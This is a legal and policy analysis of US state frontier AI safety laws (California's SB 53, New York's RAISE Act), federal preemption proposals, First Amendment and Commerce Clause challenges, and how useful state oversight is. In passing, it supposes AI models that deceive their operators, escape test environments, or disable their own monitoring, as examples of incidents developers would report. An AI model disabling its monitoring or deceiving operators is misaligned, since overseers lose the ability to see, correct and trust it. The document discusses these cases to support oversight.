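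Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, wrote to the Commerce Department on 19 February 2026 urging it to include the RAISE Act and Colorado's law in its evaluation, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. In the letter, published by Evans's office, they objected to "conflicting, burdensome, and imprudent state regulations" but accepted that existing general laws already protect consumers from many AI risks.

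Axios reported in April, and the Washington Legal Foundation in June, that the Commerce Department had not published its evaluation. The claim in some secondary accounts that the department named SB 53 on a list in March is therefore almost certainly wrong.

As of early December 2026, no federal lawsuit against either act is publicly known. The RAISE Act isn't in force yet, and no company is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. The companies most affected also have little reason to sue, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the legislature passed it and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it.

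### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

The most detailed attempt to replace the state laws came from Congress. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI.

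In return, the draft would create federal duties close to SB 53's. It uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and the same main figures for catastrophic risk, and it would require a similar public framework. Unlike SB 53, it would also require audits. Penalties could reach $1 million a day.

Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. The draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. States could still sue, but they could no longer decide what the rules should be.

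The boundary between development and deployment would cause disputes. SB 53's framework covers training and internal use, which looks like development, but its transparency report is due when a company releases a model. A court might treat this duty as deployment and leave it in force, although Trahan's office seems to have expected the bill to replace the whole law. California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance apply to every industry, so the word "specifically" might protect suits such as *People v. OpenAI*.

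Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called the preemption clause a "generational mistake" that would turn existing minimum protections into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bipartisan effort and its attention to catastrophic risk but thought its protections were too weak to justify displacing state law.

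In practice, the draft would keep states from improving their laws for three years. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would stop states from writing new laws aimed at AI development and from enforcing existing ones. It would almost certainly block Newsom's proposal to require independent testing throughout a model's development. If the draft had become law at the start of 2027, Illinois could not have begun its own annual audits in 2028, though federal audits might have taken their place.

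### The November plans and the midterm elections

House plans from November 2026 would instead set a federal minimum and let states keep stronger laws. Illinois could keep an audit requirement stricter than the federal one, and New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if Congress chose a longer one.

Deciding which law is stronger can be hard. Suppose a federal law gave companies seven days to report but covered every escape from a test environment, while New York gave them 72 hours but covered only its four categories. New York's deadline would be shorter, but the federal law would cover more incidents. Congress could avoid the problem by comparing individual duties rather than whole laws. A developer would then report every incident covered by the federal law within seven days, and those in New York's categories within 72 hours.

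Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote, so a moratorium without federal safety duties is much less likely.

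It doesn't rule out preemption. Trahan is a Democrat, and her draft shows that some in the party will accept limits on state law in exchange for federal rules. Trump can also veto a bill that leaves the states free to do more, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A bill may therefore need to include some preemption to become law in 2027.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, including the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill on frontier AI. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

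### How the states would accept federal incident reports

Both state laws already offer a way to avoid duplicate incident reports without preemption. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal standard must also be meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer can then tell Cal OES that it will follow the federal standard instead, and California treats the developer as complying for as long as it does.

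If Cal OES designated a federal rule requiring reports within seven days, a developer that chose to follow it would report to the federal government and owe California no separate report. If the developer reported on the tenth day, it would violate SB 53 even though California's own deadline is 15 days, and the state could seek a penalty for the missed federal deadline.

The federal standard doesn't have to be binding, because Cal OES can designate guidance documents. If the Super Intelligence Force published a detailed reporting standard that met SB 53's conditions, California could designate it. A company that opted in would then face a state penalty for ignoring the standard. A bare instruction to report incidents would probably not be specific enough.

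New York's clause works much the same way, but DIGIT would still receive a copy of each report. DIGIT might refuse to designate a seven-day rule because New York's deadline is 72 hours. A federal rule that had a 72-hour deadline and covered at least the same incidents would be much more likely to satisfy both states.

These clauses apply only to incident reports. A developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports under state law, and in New York file its disclosure statement. Each state also decides whether a federal standard is good enough, a choice California would not have if federal law barred stricter state rules. California must revoke a standard's designation if it no longer meets the conditions, for example because a later administration weakens it.

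### The case for one national rule

AI developers usually sell the same model in every state, so a rule made in California can affect people in Texas who had no vote on it. The executive order adds that 50 different sets of rules are especially hard on startups. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons experts that Cal OES can't match, and they need to know about dangerous models wherever the developer is based.

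A national law could also be stronger than the state laws. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would add audits and much larger penalties, and it would apply even if California and New York repealed their own acts. In June 2026, OpenAI made a related proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, as Khan (2026) explains in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. Companies would then follow a single version of rules that states had already tested.

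The argument about startups is weak for these laws because the state texts are very similar and startups below the revenue threshold have only light duties. Large developers face some real differences, such as New York's shorter deadline and Illinois' audits, but they can often meet the strictest rule everywhere and use the same framework in each state. The burden would grow if more states wrote different definitions.

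The other arguments support a federal law but do not require it to limit what states can do. Congress could require audits, give federal experts access to incident reports and set large penalties while leaving states free to do more. It could also create a single portal that sent each report to the federal government and the relevant states. Companies would have less certainty than under a uniform rule, but they would avoid most duplicate paperwork.

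A ceiling makes more sense if Congress can keep the federal rules up to date, and SB 53 suggests they might need updating soon after they pass. The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rules less than ten months after Newsom signed the law, and California officials proposed a fix within four months. Under a three-year ceiling, only Congress could have made that change.

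## Constitutional limits on state regulation of AI developers

An executive order can't void a state statute, and Congress hasn't overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so opponents who want to stop the two laws now would need a court ruling. Their two main constitutional arguments are that a state may not burden trade between the states too heavily and that it may not force companies to speak.

As of 5 December 2026, no one, including the Justice Department's litigation task force, is publicly known to have sued over either act. The best evidence of how the acts would fare in court comes from rulings on other laws, including two from 2026. A trial judge let California enforce a law that makes AI developers describe their training data, and an appeals court blocked the state from making large companies publish assessments of their climate risks.

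A company can sue before it is penalized. Elon Musk's xAI challenged California's training-data law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge allowed the case because xAI had disclosed only part of what the law might require and the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law. A developer could try a similar challenge to the RAISE Act before it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

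### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this a rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that states may not discriminate against interstate trade or burden it unduly, even where Congress has passed no law. A law that openly favors local businesses almost always fails, so New York couldn't demand safety reports only from developers based in other states.

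Courts apply the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) to laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike. Such a law stands unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at its packing house 31 miles away in California, mainly so that buyers would know the fruit came from Arizona. The grower would have had to build a new plant for about $200,000, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor.

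*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California bars the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm is. The state raises few pigs, so nearly all the burden fell on farmers elsewhere, and the producers said compliance would raise farmers' costs by about 9 percent. They argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls business in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule, and the producers lost.

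The justices disagreed about the *Pike* balancing test. Three thought that judges couldn't weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Two thought the producers hadn't shown a substantial burden, and the other four would have let the case continue. Six justices therefore kept the test in some form, and an AI developer could still use it to challenge a state law.

### A New York duty on a company that trains elsewhere

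Suppose a developer has its offices in San Francisco, trains its models in Texas, earns $2 billion a year and sells access to New Yorkers. Suppose complying with the RAISE Act costs it $4 million a year.

The act doesn't discriminate against out-of-state developers, because a developer in Albany would have the same duties. The burden is 0.2 percent of revenue, and much of that isn't due to New York, since the company already has to write nearly the same framework for California. The act could benefit New Yorkers because a cyberattack or an engineered virus could harm them wherever the model was trained. The company could argue that a published document won't stop either one, but it would have to prove that the burden clearly exceeds the benefit, and on these figures it would probably lose.

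Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argued in testimony to a House subcommittee that *Ross* doesn't protect state rules on frontier models (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025). In his view, the pork law didn't force farmers in other states to change their whole production process or the product itself. He argued that AI models are different because no laboratory could feasibly do 50 training runs, which may each last months. If one state's law changes how a company trains its model, people in every other state also get the changed model, or get it later.

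This is a good argument against a law that regulates training, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't regulate how models are trained. The developer in the example can train one model, publish one framework that covers the ten required subjects, and sell the same product everywhere. Frazier testified in September 2025, before Newsom had signed SB 53 and while New York's bill still banned the release of unreasonably risky models. His objection would have been much stronger against that ban, since a developer might not finish a model that it couldn't sell in New York. He also accepted that states may "specify disclosure obligations in particular contexts", which is close to what the two acts do.

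Frazier also made the broader claim that the threat to national security puts frontier models under exclusive federal authority. Under current law, however, states can generally legislate on matters of national importance until Congress overrides them, except in a few fields such as foreign policy.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the same hearing that the costs of state rules on frontier laboratories would outweigh any local benefits. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads* (2025), he urged Congress to override such rules without waiting for the courts. A judge applying *Pike* would want evidence of what these two acts cost, and the extra cost may be small because the largest developers already published similar documents.

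SB 53 is more exposed to constitutional challenge than the RAISE Act because it has no territorial limit. Most frontier companies, as Tran points out, are headquartered in California, and the state can plainly regulate them. A French developer with no staff, servers or customers there would have a much better case against the act, because the Supreme Court in *Ross* didn't approve laws that directly regulate outsiders with no connection to the state. But California courts normally presume that a state statute doesn't apply outside California, so a judge might exempt the French company and leave the act in force.

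The argument would be stronger if the states required more of developers. If California adopted the independent testing that Newsom's advisers recommend, and the testing delayed training by a month, customers in all 50 states would wait longer for the model. If New York then required an incompatible procedure, no single training run could satisfy both states, and the burden would be much closer to the one Frazier describes.

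So far, opponents of comparable laws have relied more on the First Amendment than on the Commerce Clause. None of xAI's three claims against the training-data law was under the Commerce Clause. Business groups did make a Commerce Clause claim against California's climate disclosure laws, but the November 2026 ruling in that case dealt only with compelled speech.

### Required facts and required opinions

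The First Amendment limits a state's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. A state that orders a company to publish something is regulating its speech. How closely a court examines the order depends on what kind of speech it is. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

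| Standard | Where it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what a speaker must say | The law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest | The law fails |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Either side can win |
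| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those potential costs, because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about the service.

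Requiring a company to state an opinion is different from requiring it to disclose a fact, because the company has to argue the state's side of a dispute. A state would be doing this if it made a soda company print that sugar is ruining the nation's health. If it only required the company to print the grams of sugar in a can, buyers could draw their own conclusions from the number.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a notice that was arguably factual. California had required pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The court reasoned that the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and that abortion was hardly an "uncontroversial" topic.

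Lower courts have since treated much less political subjects as controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have rejected required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so courts could reject a required warning that a model might cause one for the same reason.

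*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) involved a law closer to the AI laws, a California statute that made social media companies report to the attorney general on how they handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked those requirements under strict scrutiny. It suggested that a state could make a company disclose its existing moderation policies, but this law also made companies use the state's categories and so take positions on politically charged questions.

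The same court ruled that year on a law requiring online services to report the risks their products posed to children and their plans to reduce those risks. It again applied strict scrutiny, because the companies had to give opinions about which content was harmful. The law resembles SB 53 on its face, but it required companies to judge other people's speech, which created an obvious danger of censorship. Testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is an examination of the product's abilities.

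### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The only 2026 ruling on a comparable AI disclosure law concerns AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. The summary must cover twelve subjects, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted work or personal information. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while xAI's case continued.

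The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces Bernal's reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. A hospital, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood.

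xAI also claimed that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. Bernal found that claim too abstract, because the company hadn't identified anything distinctive about its own data. A similar claim against SB 53 or the RAISE Act would be weaker still, since both allow companies to redact trade secrets.

xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief on the state's side, arguing that courts should take a relaxed view of laws that require accurate information about commercial products. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* A ruling for xAI could endanger other AI disclosure laws in California, while a ruling for the state would leave SB 53's risk assessments in doubt, because AB 2013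 doesn't require any.

### The climate ruling of November 2026

The Ninth Circuit had ruled on required risk assessments nine days before that hearing. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California groups had challenged two California climate disclosure laws from 2023. A divided panel reached different conclusions about different disclosures.

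| What companies had to disclose | Kind of speech | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Commercial | Probably constitutional |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others | Noncommercial | Probably unconstitutional |
| The financial risks that climate change poses to them | Noncommercial | Probably unconstitutional |

A company's own emissions are facts about its business that matter to investors. The risk reports failed because they required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should affect their strategy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges saw these as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, made within a framework the state prescribed.

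California also needed evidence to defend the SB 253 reporting rules that the court allowed to proceed. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court credited studies showing that mandatory reporting of companies' own emissions had reduced them by about 7 to 8 percent. California has no comparable figure for SB 53, which is less than a year old. It could cite the California Report's case for transparency, but that case draws on other industries and does not measure SB 53's effects.

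The ruling is preliminary, and WilmerHale thinks further review is likely. It concerns climate law, but its distinction between facts and predictions is relevant to SB 53 because the documents that SB 53 requires contain both.

### Frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports

The basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, are the easiest to defend. They fit Bernal's reasoning well because they are much like the information on a product label and help customers choose.

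The part of either act most open to constitutional challenge is the requirement that large frontier developers add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to those reports. Suppose a developer reports that its model correctly answered 62 of 100 questions about laboratory work with viruses, which is a fact about a test. If the developer adds that the model is unlikely to help a terrorist cause mass casualties, it is making a prediction that depends partly on what other people will do. The climate court was skeptical both of predictions and of disclosures about other people's conduct.

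The climate-risk law failed even though it let companies reach their own conclusions, so California would have a weak argument if it said that a company only has to summarize the assessments it made, whatever they concluded. A better argument is that AI developers are describing the dangers of their own product, while the climate reports covered how changes in the world might affect a company. Some of this information helps customers, since a bank choosing a model may well want to know whether it deceives its operators. Information about the risk that a stranger will use the model to build a weapon is harder to justify that way. It mainly serves public safety, which gives the state a stronger reason for the law but ties the disclosure less closely to a commercial transaction.

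Frameworks fall in between because they describe a company's own policy, and the *X Corp.* court suggested that states can require companies to disclose existing policies. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require a company to have a policy, which must cover the subjects the state lists and use the state's definition of catastrophic risk. A developer that considers such risks imaginary would still have to write about them. The states could reply that requiring a company to adopt a safety plan regulates its conduct, much like requiring a factory to have an emergency plan. Companies can also fill the document with their own views and choose their own thresholds, which makes the frameworks weak as safety rules but helps the states' defense.

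Incident reports are easier to defend because they go to officials in confidence and mostly record events. Bernal distinguished laws that make companies speak directly to the public from laws that make them report to the government. PPC Land notes that he relied on a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, for the rule that public disclosures generally get strict scrutiny unless they are commercial speech. A developer reporting a deceptive model must judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, but the rest of the report is a date and a description.

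Confidentiality isn't a complete defense, since the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the reports on risks to children even though they were also confidential. The periodic summaries of risk from internal use are more like those reports than like an accident report, because they contain assessments of what might happen.

| Document | What it mostly contains | Closest ruling | Risk in court |
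|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts in a transparency report | Facts about a product | AB 2013, in the state's favor so far | Low |
| Critical safety incident report | Facts about an event, told to officials | *Stolfi*'s distinction between public and government reports | Low |
| Frontier AI framework | The company's own policy on subjects the state chose | *X Corp.*, which points both ways | Moderate |
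| Confidential summary of risk from internal use | Predictions, told to officials | The children's safety reports, against the state | Moderate to high |
| Public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Test results and predictions | The climate-risk reports, against the state | High |

These ratings apply best to California, because New York is in the Second Circuit, where the Ninth Circuit's decisions aren't binding. In 2009 the Second Circuit used the lenient *Zauderer* approach to uphold New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts, so courts there may review the RAISE Act more leniently. However, a calorie count is a simple fact, and that case came nine years before *NIFLA*.

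A court could also block one duty and leave the rest in force, but it would first have to decide whether the legislature would have wanted the rest to stand alone. That question is still open for California's emissions law. SB 53 could probably work without the public risk summaries, since its incident reports and whistleblower rules don't depend on them.

To lower the risk, Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts instead of judgments, tie disclosures to a company's products and avoid imposing the state's view of a contested issue. For SB 53, this could mean requiring developers to name the tests they ran, report the scores and list the safeguards they switched on, without requiring a forecast of catastrophe. Readers would lose the company's opinion of the danger, but outside experts could interpret the scores for themselves.

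In the climate ruling, the court also mentioned regulating emissions directly as a less restrictive way to cut them. By the same logic, a judge might tell California to require safeguards for dangerous models instead of making companies write about the danger. Requiring safeguards would ease the First Amendment problem but strengthen the Commerce Clause objection, because a required safeguard could change the model that everyone in the country uses.

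## Whether state law keeps safety oversight alive

If Congress and the courts leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act in place, the leading AI developers will have legal safety duties set by states rather than the federal government. Supporters of such laws argue that federalism, which divides power between the national government and the states, therefore keeps oversight going while Congress does nothing. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) made an early version of this case, arguing that a California law didn't have to be a perfect substitute for a federal one, only better than having none.

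The full argument runs as follows:

- A few large states can bind the leading developers.
- Those companies then follow one standard throughout the country.
- Other states copy the law.
- Congress learns from the states' experience.
- Oversight therefore survives without a federal law.

Supporters of state AI safety laws tend to stress different arguments for them. Brookings relies mostly on California's hold over the industry, while CSIS treats the states as test beds for Congress. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that states can create "a de facto national standard" by passing matching laws. Anthropic (2025) preferred federal rules but endorsed SB 53 because AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington." The approach also has some support on the right. *Regulating the Frontier*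 (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point."

### Whether a few states can bind the leading developers

California is in an unusually strong position to regulate AI companies. In 2024 Brookings counted 32 of Forbes' top 50 AI companies there, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in the state. California also produced 14.5 percent of the country's economic output. A company could leave the California market to escape the law, but it would lose far more in sales than it would save by not writing a framework. New York has fewer developers, but it also has customers that AI companies would not want to lose.

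Brookings also noted that Democrats control California's government by wide margins, so the state can pass technology laws that would stall in a divided Congress. But the veto of SB 1047 shows that one-party control doesn't guarantee a strong law.

The compute threshold limits California's reach more than geography does. The state can regulate nearly every leading American developer, but its threshold may exclude many of their models. CSIS cites a May 2026 list from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI models. The list included only three models above 10^26 operations, which were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concluded that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too narrow, since Anthropic accepts that SB 53 applies to it and outsiders can't see developers' training records. But Anthropic later disclosed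 that most of its 2026 models fell below the threshold, which also suggests that the threshold excludes many models.

### Whether companies follow one standard everywhere

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a single compliance document to cover several governments' rules. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "the baseline legal requirements of various frontier AI laws," including SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements."

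Publishing safety frameworks also benefits people outside California. A researcher in Texas can read a company's framework and point out when the company breaks it. The other parts of SB 53 are less useful outside the state. Texas officials don't automatically receive the confidential incident reports that go to Cal OES, and the Texas attorney general can't sue under the law.

The two documents are good evidence of uniform paperwork, but they don't show that state law changed how either company tests its models. California's influence is also uncertain, because European law might have led OpenAI to publish a similar document anyway.

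OpenAI had once asked California to rely more on other governments' rules than SB 53 does. According to PYMNTS, Lehane wrote that the state should treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 accepts only federal standards in place of its own, and only for incident reports.

### How far other states have copied California

The evidence is strongest here. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) found that the New York act copies California's text in many places, including most of the legislative findings. Bills elsewhere share much of this structure but differ on audits and on which developers they cover. The table gives their status in mid-2026, mostly from CSIS's comparison.

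| State | Status | Main differences from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| New York: RAISE Act | Enacted | 72-hour deadline for incident reports; a dedicated office that can make rules |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Enacted | Mandatory yearly audits from 2028 |
| Massachusetts: S. 2630 | Bill | Few; like SB 53, it leaves outside evaluation optional |
| Michigan: H.B. 4668 | Bill, not close to passing | Mandatory audits; coverage based on spending; developers decide whether and how to report incidents |

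States that follow California's law can end up weakening their own bills. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with other bills moving quickly toward California's mild version once it was settled. New York's bill lost its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models this way, but it gained a requirement for transparency reports. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the bill the legislature first passed did not require them.

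New state laws also aren't separate pieces of evidence that the approach works. CSIS found that many of the same people and companies shaped the American and European rules. For example, Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California Report and was vice chair of the group that drafted the European code's transparency rules. When legislatures take advice from the same experts and copy one another's text, their agreement is evidence that the text can pass, but not that it prevents harm.

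Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that most often support these laws, have different goals for how other states copy them. Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site, describes Anthropic's strategy as a ratchet, in which each state requires more than the one before. Anthropic backed the audit law in Illinois and then a proposal in Massachusetts to require leading companies to hire independent evaluators. OpenAI wants the states to adopt the same rules. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy*, citing Politico, describes a state-by-state lobbying effort to make those rules as favorable to the company as possible.

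In an article published on 15 July 2026, Lehane listed the core of the common standard as published frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits, and warned states that adding much more could lead to "policy creep". Hugging Face disclosed the break-in the next day. Within six weeks, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53. According to the news site Forkast, it also backed AB 1864, a California bill on biological threats from AI. If every state had waited for the others before changing its law, they would all have kept the same gap in their reporting rules.

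### Whether Congress learns from the states

Federal drafters have borrowed from the states. CSIS points to the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which uses the same main elements as the state laws. The draft also adopts independent verification organizations, the kind of state-recognized outside evaluators that Virginia and Connecticut had recently written into law.

But the draft appeared in June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect and before California had published any report on incidents. Its sponsors could borrow the state's wording, but they couldn't yet know how well the law worked. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's experiment can offer "real-world evidence" for federal policy. That evidence would have to include how many incidents companies report and whether officials find the reports useful. The first yearly summaries could start to provide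 it in 2027, if Cal OES includes enough detail.

The states have also kept the 10^26 threshold that the federal government dropped along with President Biden's executive order, and the threshold has shaped bills across the country.

A strong state law can also make a federal one harder to pass. Brookings gives the example of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in 2022. Californians in Congress, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi, feared that it would give their constituents weaker protection than California's privacy law. Some analyses found the federal bill stronger overall, but the resistance, along with a partisan dispute over preemption, delayed it until the session ended, so people in states without a privacy law gained no protection from it. The same could happen with AI if California's delegation rejected a federal bill that was stronger on audits but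 weaker on incident reports.

### Rules for people who had no vote

Adam Thierer objects mainly on democratic grounds. He testified to Congress that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." States are supposed to be laboratories that try different policies, but that doesn't work if companies everywhere follow the strictest one. If Texas decided that AI developers needn't publish anything, Texans would still use models from companies that followed California's law, so Texas could never learn the effects of its lighter policy.

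Supporters' own argument depends on California's rules spreading to other states, so they can't deny that the rules affect Texans, who have no vote on them. A better reply is that Texans would have no vote without a state or federal law either, because executives in San Francisco would then decide what to disclose about their models. Texans do elect members of Congress, which can replace California's rules whenever it agrees on better ones.

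That reply is convincing for disclosure, which gives Texans information and burdens them very little, but it would be less convincing for rules that changed or delayed the product. Reason's *California wants to write America's AI rules* (2026) reported in September that Newsom's expert panel was considering "kill switches", or ways to shut a model down, and that its rules could spread nationwide. Only a few months earlier, CSIS had found that kill switches had lost support in state legislatures. If California ordered a shutdown, people in every state could lose a service they used.

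Other large states could try the same thing with different aims. Brookings noted that Texas and Florida were already making technology policy from a conservative point of view. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin calls the danger a "50-state tollbooth problem", like the one that slowed shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany.

Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded in February 2026 that California's and New York's laws on frontier models had not created the large extra burden that supporters of preemption had predicted. Illinois has since required audits, which cost developers more than submitting the same framework to another state, but a developer can still satisfy all three states with one safety program.

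### What states don't know and can't control

Thierer also argues that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal agencies. He would give oversight to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models. Lehane agrees that states shouldn't manage major national security risks or do highly technical reviews.

Phillips-Robins and Singer are more sympathetic to the laws but also have doubts, because neither act explains how officials should analyze an incident report or a summary of risk from internal use. Suppose a company tells Cal OES that an unreleased model has become better at designing viruses. Someone there must judge whether the company's tests were sound, whether its safeguards are adequate, and whom to warn. Without staff who can do that, the report may have little effect.

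States can fix part of this by hiring. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Cal OES. The report's list of contributors also shows how hard it is for governments to compete for such people. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's first working group, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, now works at OpenAI.

DIGIT is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. That experience should help officials judge whether a developer protects its model weights properly, but it is less useful for judging whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

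Hiring can't give a state the federal government's secrets or its legal powers. California can't control exports of AI chips, and Brookings notes that the state has little influence over military use or international agreements. By contrast, CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive blocking non-U.S. citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. If a foreign army were using an American model to plan cyberattacks, a report to Cal OES could alert the federal government, which alone could respond with export controls.

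The objection therefore justifies a strong federal role but not the removal of the state one. A state doesn't need classified information to notice that a company hasn't published a required document, or to compare the company's promises with its actions. By mid-2026, CAISI had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Those tests could supply the technical judgment that states lack, though the agreements are voluntary and state officials would need access to the results.

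### Sharing reports and expertise

States could also pool what they learn. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing financial-regulatory platform as a secure channel for confidential AI safety reports. He focuses on models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. New York's AI office is part of its financial regulator, so it may find such a platform easier to use than an ordinary technology agency would.

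If a developer reported to DIGIT that one of its internal models had begun disabling its own monitoring, officials in Illinois could, under the proposal, read the report soon afterward and ask whether the developer's auditors had noticed the same thing. Today they might learn of it only from the company or the press.

New York already has some of the legal authority it would need, since DIGIT may share summaries of internal risk with other government bodies. California is less able to share information in return, because SB 53 doesn't clearly allow Cal OES to send anything to another state.

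Sharing a report about a model's weaknesses with more offices creates more places from which someone could steal it. A state that received the reports would also need people who could understand them. And sharing wouldn't reveal any incidents that fall outside the legal definition, because a shared report contains no more than the original.

States might therefore benefit more from sharing experts than documents. California has followed Virginia and Connecticut in providing for independent verification organizations. If these states recognized one another's evaluators, they could share a small group of specialists instead of each recruiting its own. A developer could then have its model tested once and use the result in several states, which would also partly address the concern about tollbooths.

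### Four senses of oversight

Another objection is that making developers disclose information doesn't control what they do. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 calls the bill a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. Whether that counts as oversight depends on which of four things the word means. The table shows how much of each SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide.

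| Sense of oversight | What the laws provide | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Information reaching the public | Frameworks and transparency reports | Individual incident reports, internal risk summaries and redacted passages |
| Information reaching the state | Incident reports and internal risk summaries; ownership details in New York | Most incidents that injure nobody; in California, a power to demand more detail about an incident |
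| Power to punish | Civil penalties when large developers fail to disclose, mislead the public or break their own frameworks | Penalties for causing harm or for releasing a dangerous model |
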